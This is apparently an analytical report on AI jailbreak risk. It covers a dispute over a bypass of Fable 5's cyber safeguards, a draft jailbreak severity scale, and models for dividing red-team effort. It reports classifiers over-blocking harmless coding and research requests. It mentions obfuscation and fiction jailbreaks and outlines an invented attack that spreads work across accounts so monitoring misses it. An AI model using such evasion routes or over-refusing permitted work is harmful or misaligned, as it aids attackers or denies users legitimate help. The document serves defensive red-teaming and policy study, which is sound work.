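When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. In July, one of the department's under secretaries told a House committee that the original decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

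### What weaker models could do

Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On the day of the order, the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said the government had approved the release, and a source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

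Anthropic then tried the tasks from the Amazon report on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Sonnet 4.6, three versions of Opus, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest models.

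More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position within two days of the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report and thought the model had done what it was meant to do, which was help find and patch bugs, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*. She was a qualified reviewer, but Anthropic had picked her; CEPA notes that the company gave her the report and asked for her assessment.

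The comparison tests show that other models could produce the answers in the report, but they are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders need that help, but to block searches for flaws that no other model can find. Both kinds of search can begin with the same request, and nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The bypass that Amazon demonstrated on simple flaws might therefore have worked on difficult ones too.

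According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic argued before the order that other models could do the same things, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Nolan relays one official's view that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. So Anthropic was judging the bypass by what it had unlocked so far, while the officials were worried about what it might unlock next.

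A better test would have applied the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find and compared the results with those of Mythos 5. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its own jailbreak of GPT-5.6 on a full set of hacking tasks. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the tasks in the report. Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it is part of the department that imposed the controls, but even strong safeguards can have a serious gap.

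### A classifier for one technique

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company expects any information the model gives to be too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

This was a rapid response to one example, as Peng and colleagues had proposed, but it may have denied attackers very little. Anthropic had shown in tests that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and had said that other public models could do so without a bypass. Someone who used the technique on simple flaws could therefore have got much the same help from the replacement model. The classifier would matter more if the technique also worked on difficult flaws.

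The classifier also raised more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, but even a small increase affects many people. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use the reported technique. The classifier would stop 99 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 500 of the other requests, it would interrupt about 2,000 legitimate requests a day, or about 20 for every attempt it blocked.

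Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many harmless requests before the change, because Anthropic had set an unusually large safety margin. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes how its writer triggered them while using Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, and Opus 4.8 took over. It also notes that many security researchers have complained that such blocks hinder defensive work.

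### The public claims of launch week

The Amazon report came from a company's private testing. Hobbyists were making separate claims on social media that week. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced that he had broken Fable 5 with disguised characters and fictional stories, among other techniques.

Anthropic disputed this in comments to SecurityWeek, which VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* summarises. The company said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the posted answers and that others contained general information from public sources.

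The hobbyists' claims seem to have played no part in the suspension. Officials said their concern came from another company or a trusted partner, which several news organisations identified as Amazon. Anthropic also traces the order to Amazon's report. The hobbyists' posts may have added to general alarm, but none of the officials quoted in these accounts mentioned them.

Publicity didn't determine which jailbreak got attention. Few people had seen the Amazon researchers' finding, but their chief executive could call the Treasury Secretary. A bounty hunter with a more dangerous jailbreak would probably have sent it through a web form. An important customer or a senior manager can divert a red team in the same way by asking it to test a particular jailbreak.

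### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is drafting the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is meant to help developers decide which findings to fix first and to give governments a consistent basis for deciding when to act. It covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it would not rate one that helped with biological weapons.

A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

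| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
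| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The capability gain axis depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows cybersecurity, while the ease of weaponization axis depends on how skilled the attacker has to be with language models. A jailbreak could be very hard to use and still give experts something they could not get elsewhere.

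The reviewer adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it is.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below and calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. Adding scores makes sense on a logarithmic scale, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

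log a + log b = log(a × b).

The total harm from a jailbreak is also roughly a product of the damage from each use, the number of tasks the jailbreak works on and the number of people who can use it. The special rule for capability gain fits this, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra harm however many people use it. A zero for discoverability, by contrast, lowers the total but does not cancel the other scores.

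Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the model has produced one exceptionally dangerous output, the developer can't fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unfixed one.

The floor makes it harder for a company to understate an embarrassing finding. But the company may still score the axes itself, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. Judging by its comparison tests, Anthropic would probably have given the Amazon jailbreak that zero. An official who believed the technique unlocked the full abilities of Mythos would have scored it near the maximum. The scale would have helped by narrowing their dispute to one testable question, but they would still have needed to run the test.

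### Log4Shell at three dates

Capability gain depends on the date of the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In all three of its hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw. The first two cases are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, and both get a higher rating than the third, which is set in the present day. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain in the third case is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

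The example also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a level. A technique that found Log4Shell in 2021 but worked on nothing else would have scored zero for breadth, yet a new flaw in software that runs almost everywhere could have done enormous damage. Anthropic lists this kind of output as a reason for a higher level.

A rating can therefore go out of date even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes. If open-weight models match a closed model's cyber abilities after four to seven months, as AISI estimated, a jailbreak that gives a large capability gain in January could give almost none by August. A rating can also become too low when the developer releases a stronger model, because a technique that scored low on the old model may unlock something new on its successor. An attacker who saves a jailbreak is waiting for this to happen. Developers would need to rescore old techniques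 at every major release.

### Discoverability

Of the scale's axes, discoverability most directly favours visible jailbreaks. Suppose two jailbreaks unlock the same abilities, work on the same range of tasks and are equally easy to use. The first is on a public forum and gets the top score for discoverability. The second took a specialist several months to find and gets zero, so it may be rated at a lower severity level.

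This is sensible when a developer has reports of both jailbreaks and has to decide which to fix first. Thousands of people may already be using the public one. If only a trusted tester knows the other, the developer probably has time to prepare a careful fix. Evidence on the rediscovery of software flaws, though disputed, suggests that most privately known flaws stay secret for at least a few months.

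The same score is misleading as a guide to what capable malicious actors have, because they can spend months on specialist work and the methods they keep to themselves are hard for others to obtain. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret and one that a hostile group spent months developing could both score zero, even though only the first is in safe hands.

None of the four axes measures how long a jailbreak stays hidden, which can affect how much harm it does. Suppose 2,000 people use a public jailbreak, while five people hold a private one that unlocks the same abilities. If both last equally long, the private jailbreak is worse only if each holder does more than 400 times as much harm as a typical public user. But the private one may last much longer. If the developer blocks the public one after two days, its users have 4,000 person-days of access (2,000 × 2). If nobody notices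 the private one for 180 days, its holders have 900 (5 × 180). The private jailbreak is then worse if each holder does more than about 4.4 times as much harm per day as a typical public user.

This matters mainly for deciding what to look for. Once the developer knows about a private jailbreak, it is no longer hidden from them and they can start on a fix. A reviewer who learns that a criminal group has the technique can also use the rule about raising levels. Anthropic doesn't include the holder's identity in its examples, but it describes those examples as incomplete.

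Confidentiality also affects the severity rating. When a developer requires bounty hunters to sign non-disclosure agreements, trusted reporters keep more findings secret, and those findings score lower. The lower score is justified as long as nobody else finds the jailbreak. If someone publishes it, its discoverability score immediately rises to the maximum, perhaps before the developer has a fix ready.

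Reviewers can only rate jailbreaks that someone has found. A developer might have 50 reports, none above CJS-1, and be unaware of a technique that would rate as critical. The ratings are even less informative if most reports come from people trying the same public ideas. High discoverability scores would then direct attention to the techniques that the developer is most likely to find anyway.

### Criticism and later development

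The most detailed criticism comes from Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. It welcomes the idea but compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws. Many organisations used CVSS scores for years to decide what to patch, although the scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw or what they could reach through it.

Patching data supports this concern. In the comparison by Jacobs and colleagues, severity scores predicted attacks much worse than EPSS did. Like those scores, the jailbreak scale has no axis for evidence of real attacks. Active use does affect Anthropic's response, since the company promises to begin work immediately on a jailbreak that is, for example, doing devastating damage to power grids or banks. But less dramatic evidence, such as a jailbreak that keeps turning up in the accounts of banned criminals,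 has no clear place in the score.

Resilient Cyber also argues that the score should reflect where the model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's systems by itself than in a customer-service chatbot. The scale can't capture this difference if it gives each technique a single level. The developer could publish a base level for each customer to adjust, but according to the newsletter, most organisations never made such adjustments to CVSS scores.

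Another problem is that AI companies are drafting a scale that will rate weaknesses in their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets standards for software security. OWASP is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 when the article appeared. The article's writer is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral, but the other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency. If the two efforts stay separate, a developer and a regulator could give the same jailbreak different ratings.

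At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's post still described the scale as an early draft.

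## Dividing red-team effort between visible and hypothesised attacks

The severity scale covers only known jailbreaks, so a red team planning its 1,000 hours needs a measure that also covers hypothesised attacks. The obvious choice is expected harm, the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The team should spend each hour where it prevents the most expected harm.

### Why counts of reports are a poor guide

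The value of another hour on one kind of attack is roughly

expected harm from that kind of attack × the fraction of it that another hour would remove.

The number of reports of an attack depends on its visibility rate as well as on how common it is, and it leaves out how much damage each attack does. It also doesn't indicate what more testing would achieve. For example, a developer may have 500 reports of a technique that its classifiers already block, so another hour of testing it will probably find nothing.

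How often a tactic appears can be a poor guide to its risk. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 malicious actions, of which only 0.7% involved moving between machines inside a victim's network. Ranking tactics by frequency would put this one near the bottom, although it was the strongest marker of a high-risk user. The number of different techniques a user tried was also only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27).

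### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without any testing, visible attacks would cause L_A = 10 units of harm and hypothesised attacks would cause L_B units. Each hour of testing removes a constant fraction of the harm that remains, so after x hours a loss of L shrinks to

L e^(−kx).

The team can replay and fix known attacks quickly, so k_A is higher for visible attacks (0.005) than k_B is for hypothesised ones (0.002). The first hour spent on visible attacks removes about 0.5% of their harm, compared with about 0.2% for hypothesised attacks.

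After x hours, the next hour prevents about kLe^(−kx) units of harm. If this figure is higher for one group, the team can reduce the total harm by moving an hour to that group. The best division therefore makes the two figures equal:

k_A L_A e^(−k_A x_A) = k_B L_B e^(−k_B x_B).

The hours add up to 1,000, so the time for visible attacks is

x_A = [ln(k_A L_A / (k_B L_B)) + 1,000 k_B] / (k_A + k_B).

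| Harm from hypothesised attacks without testing (L_B) | Best hours for visible attacks | Best hours for hypothesised attacks | Harm left by the best division | Harm left if visible attacks get every hour | Harm left if hypothesised attacks get every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 647 | 353 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 10.3 |
| 10 | 417 | 583 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 187 | 813 | 13.8 | 50.1 | 16.8 |

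L_B varies 25-fold in the table, but the best plan always divides the hours between visible and hypothesised attacks. Spending every hour on visible attacks would be best only if L_B were below about 0.17, and spending every hour on hypothesised attacks only if it were above about 185.

The rule also determines the order of work. If L_B is 10, the first hour prevents 0.05 units of harm when spent on visible attacks and 0.02 when spent on hypothesised ones, so the team should begin with visible attacks. After 183 hours, the next hour would prevent the same amount of harm whichever kind of attack it was spent on. From then on, the team should spend two hours in every seven on visible attacks.

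A team that does not know whether L_B is 2 or 50 could plan for 10 and give visible attacks 417 hours. This would leave 35% more harm than the best plan if L_B were 2, and 22% more if it were 50. Spending everything on visible attacks would leave 3.6 times as much harm as the best plan if L_B were 50. A rough guess at L_B is therefore enough to avoid the worst mistakes.

The team can gain more by getting better at testing hypotheses than by refining how it divides its hours. If k_B doubled to 0.004 with L_B at 10, the best plan would reduce the remaining harm from 4.4 units to 2.2 but change the hours for visible attacks by only about 50.

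The formula simplifies real testing. A hypothesis may be wrong, in which case the hours spent on it remove no harm. A fix for a visible attack may also block some hypothesised ones, which would make the hours spent on visible attacks more valuable than the formula implies.

### Writing hypotheses that testing can answer

The hypothesis "A sophisticated actor could use the model for cyberattacks" is too vague to test, because a team could work on it for 1,000 hours, find nothing and still believe it.

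NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers write a list of threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names an actor, the harmful task, how the actor would use the model and how this would lead to harm. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a government could use automated bug-finding for different purposes. The draft also recommends estimating the likelihood and impact of each profile, taking into account how many such actors exist and what other tools they already have.

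The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also recommends stating assumptions about the attacker's skills, tools and resources. Wang and colleagues would also have the red team state whether the attacker knows which model she is using and whether she can keep probing it. The Forum suggests looking for bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker is most likely to get stuck without the model's help. A red team that tests these steps first learns more per hour than one that starts with steps the attacker could manage alone.

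Here is an invented hypothesis with enough detail to test:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Three criminals who can program but have never written an exploit |
| Goal | To break into a hospital group and demand a ransom |
| Resources | Six weeks, $20,000 and ten accounts |
| Route | Spreading the project across accounts as routine software maintenance |
| Suspected weakness | Monitoring does not connect the accounts |
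| Test | Programmers with a similar background attempt an equivalent project against a mock network |
| What would count against it | Monitoring connects the accounts before the testers finish a third of the work |
| When to stop | After 135 hours without success |

The team should write down the last two rows before it starts. Otherwise, testers can dismiss a failed attempt by saying that a cleverer attacker would have succeeded, or ask for another week because they are enjoying the work.

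The 135 hours come from the same rule as before. Suppose the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the weakness exists. If it does, each hour of testing has a 1% chance of finding it, and fixing it would prevent 20 units of harm. The first hour is then worth 0.3 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.06 units. After n hours without success, the probability that the weakness exists falls to

0.3e^(−0.01n) / (0.7 + 0.3e^(−0.01n)).

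This reaches 10% after about 135 hours, when another hour would prevent only 0.02 units. If the team could prevent that much per hour elsewhere, it should move on at that point.

The 1% is the hardest of these figures to estimate. A colleague could plant a similar weakness in a test copy of the system without telling the testers where it is, then time how long they take to find it. If the testers never find the planted weakness, their failure to find a real one is very weak evidence that none exists.

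### Who should do the testing

NIST advises choosing testers for their subject knowledge, independence from the developer and range of perspectives. Testers should have no incentive to fail. Someone who owns shares in the company, for example, may not want to delay a launch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* would exclude such people and pay testers for getting past the safeguards.

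Suitable experts can be hard to find, especially for biological and chemical weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is closely guarded. Few people know both a dangerous subject and how to jailbreak a model. A developer could pair an experienced jailbreaker, who tries to obtain answers, with a virologist, who judges whether they are useful.

Even a good team will usually have less time than a serious attacker. NIST suggests making up for this by giving the team more access or an easier task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes giving the red team extra advantages, because a bad actor might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the team separate from the people who build the safeguards, who may share each other's blind spots. The think tank IAPS (2024) asked NIST to recommend "adversary simulation", in which testers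 imitate well-resourced and persistent attackers.

Giving testers advantages that outsiders lack makes it more reassuring when they fail to break the system, but harder to interpret when they succeed. If testers who can see the classifiers' verdicts break the system in two days, an outsider might need two months or never manage it. The team could remove the advantages one at a time to see which ones the attack depended on.

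Testers often have to use a harmless substitute because the real task would be dangerous or illegal. NIST recommends a substitute that is at least as easy as the real task. A team that fails at such a substitute would probably have failed at the real task, whereas failure at a harder substitute is much weaker evidence of this.

A developer's own risk policies may steer its hypotheses towards unskilled attackers. AI companies' safety frameworks include cyber thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum found that these thresholds mostly concern help for people with limited expertise, or attacks that a model can carry out alone. Amazon's, for example, refers to a moderately skilled person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. The frameworks generally don't set thresholds for state hacking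 groups and similar actors. The Forum's explanation is that such groups may gain less from the models at first, though it acknowledges that they may be able to do the most harm. A red team that took its hypotheses only from these thresholds would therefore write very few about capable malicious actors.

### Turning hours into a risk estimate

The allocation rule needs a figure for harm, while red teams usually report how many attacks worked or how long they took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps: the developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether these are sufficient. The last step is difficult without a way to convert the evidence into an estimate of risk. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that red teaming can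 measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI researchers helped write, describes one way to measure the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number answered against the time each tester spent getting past the safeguards. Banning testers would waste their time, so the developer instead tells them when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which sets the penalty.

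The developer then compares these delays with how long attackers are likely to persist. Expected annual harm is

aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people keep trying. Safeguards change p(t). If someone without safeguards in the way makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

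A simplified example shows how the testing results enter the estimate. Ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause 100 units of harm. Each person needs 200 answers to have a 30% chance of success, and anyone who stops earlier fails. With no safeguards, collecting the answers takes 20 days, and half of the people persist that long. The expected harm is 10 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 150 units a year.

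Now suppose the red team finds that getting past the safeguards adds 40 days. If only 5% of people would persist for 60 days, expected harm falls to 15 units. Then a tester discovers a technique that cuts the delay to 5 days. If 40% would persist for 25 days, expected harm rises to 120 units. Blocking this technique would therefore prevent up to 105 units of harm a year, which the developer can compare with the value of other work.

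The published model covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes a successful attempt takes at least two weeks, so it is a poor fit for harms that need only a few requests. It also assumes the number of attempts a year stays the same after a new jailbreak appears, although news of the jailbreak might well encourage more people to try. *An Example Safety Case* calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer could draw a separate curve for capable malicious actors, but would have little evidence about how many there are or when they give up.

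### What visible attacks are good for

Developers learn of an unrepresentative selection of attacks. How much this matters depends on what they use the attacks for.

The safest use of a public jailbreak is as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. Every new release should have to pass it. The selection problem does not affect this use, because the test only shows whether this attack works on this model. The developer should keep some versions of each attack out of the classifier's training data, since it might otherwise pass by recognising the exact prompts.

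Visible attacks are also useful for generating variants. Peng and colleagues blocked many new attacks by imitating a single example, and Timm and colleagues broke two leading models by recombining public techniques. When testers rarely find jailbreaks, *An Example Safety Case* suggests that the developer make several edited versions of each one found, give them to different testers and check how well its patching handles them. These uses don't require the original attack to be typical. But variants stay close to a known attack, so a team that finds no working variants has learned little about unrelated methods.

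A visible attack can also show which layer is weak. If an attack gets past a classifier, that proves the classifier can fail, however the developer heard about it. The team can then check whether monitoring would have flagged the same conversation and whether anyone would have banned the account. But the selection problem returns if the team counts which layer fails most often, because nearly all public jailbreaks target refusals and classifiers. Identity checks may have a clean record only because hardly anyone who publishes jailbreaks has attacked them.

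Public jailbreaks are least reliable for forecasting what the next attacker will do. They are a reasonable guide to what casual users will try next month, since many of these users will copy the same posts. To forecast what capable malicious actors will do, the developer would need to know how often such actors' attacks become public, and it doesn't know this.

Developers can still use visible attacks to form hypotheses about capable attackers, though not to judge how likely those hypotheses are. NIST recommends using case studies and expert opinion to inform threat profiles and find gaps in the list. For example, a developer that reads about the hacktivist with stolen API keys could ask what a better-funded group would do with similar access.

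### Attackers who react

The main objection to the allocation rule is that probabilities mean little when the attacker can respond to the defence. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council made this criticism of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, which assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices much as if they were chance events. But terrorists choose their methods partly in response to the defences they expect. If the government stockpiles a vaccine for one disease, an attack with that disease becomes less likely and one with another disease may become more likely. The committee wanted models that treated the terrorist as an intelligent adversary.

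Red teams have the same problem. Blocking the visible attacks may push some offenders towards hypothesised ones, so L_B depends partly on how well the team deals with L_A. A developer can roughly allow for this by estimating how much of the harm will move elsewhere. If an hour spent on visible attacks blocks 0.05 units of harm but half of that harm returns by another route, the net reduction is 0.025 units. Records of banned users provide some evidence for this estimate. The operator of the life-science platform, for example, returned within days.

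Game theory offers a more thorough answer, because it makes the attacker's choice part of the calculation. Suppose one capable attacker can use either kind of attack and will choose whichever lets her do more damage. L_A and L_B now stand for the damage she could do by each route. If one route leaves her more than the other, she will take it, so the developer should make the two equal:

L_A e^(−k_A x_A) = L_B e^(−k_B x_B).

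When L_A and L_B are both 10, visible attacks get 286 hours instead of 417, and the attacker can do 2.4 units of damage with either kind of attack. Under the earlier plan, she could have done 1.2 units with a visible attack or 3.1 with a hypothesised one, so she would have chosen the hypothesised one.

| L_B | Hours for visible attacks if attackers don't react | Hours for visible attacks if one attacker picks the weaker route |
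|---|---|---|
| 2 | 647 | 516 |
| 10 | 417 | 286 |
| 50 | 187 | 56 |

Visible attacks get 131 fewer hours in every row. Hypothesised attacks take longer to bring down to the same level. Even against this attacker, visible attacks get some of the hours.

The game has its own weaknesses. The developer has to know what the attacker wants and what each route is worth to her, which may be harder to estimate than a probability. The attacker also has to know which route is weaker, but from outside she sees only answers, refusals and bans. The developer can include only the routes it has thought of, so the game leaves out completely unexpected attacks, just as a list of probabilities does.

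Most offenders probably don't behave like this attacker. Evidence from software security suggests that many keep using an old method while it works, and a team that planned only for strategists might leave those old methods usable. Because the first calculation suits the many who copy and the second suits the few who can choose, a team that expects both could reasonably pick a figure between the two. For L_B = 10, that means roughly 290 to 420 hours for visible attacks.

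An open-weight model adds a third route to the game. If the attacker could do 3 units of damage with it, the developer would gain nothing by reducing the damage possible through both closed-model routes below 3.

### What developers say they do

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), its members test safeguards both individually and together, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Methods can include internal teams, outside red teams, bug bounties, access for researchers, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. Some developers have begun to explore ways to estimate the remaining risk from the results.

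According to the Forum's 2026 report on cyber risks, several also use threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how. The Forum recommends updating threat models with incident reports and threat intelligence, because attackers keep trying things the original exercise missed.

Anthropic reports that after the study of banned accounts, it expanded its classifiers and other detectors to catch techniques associated with high risk scores, instead of concentrating on the most common ones. It is also developing ways to detect an AI agent that carries out many steps of an attack by itself, a pattern that MITRE's catalogue doesn't cover. Prioritising techniques by risk score is close to the allocation rule, although a risk score is not an estimate of expected harm.

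Companies also share some of what they find, but they learn nothing from this about attacks that none of them has seen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared information under their agreement, which covers jailbreaks, possible attackers and dangerous model abilities.

These accounts describe testing methods but don't give the share of testing time that any company spends on visible attacks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company divides its effort even roughly as its own risk estimates would imply.
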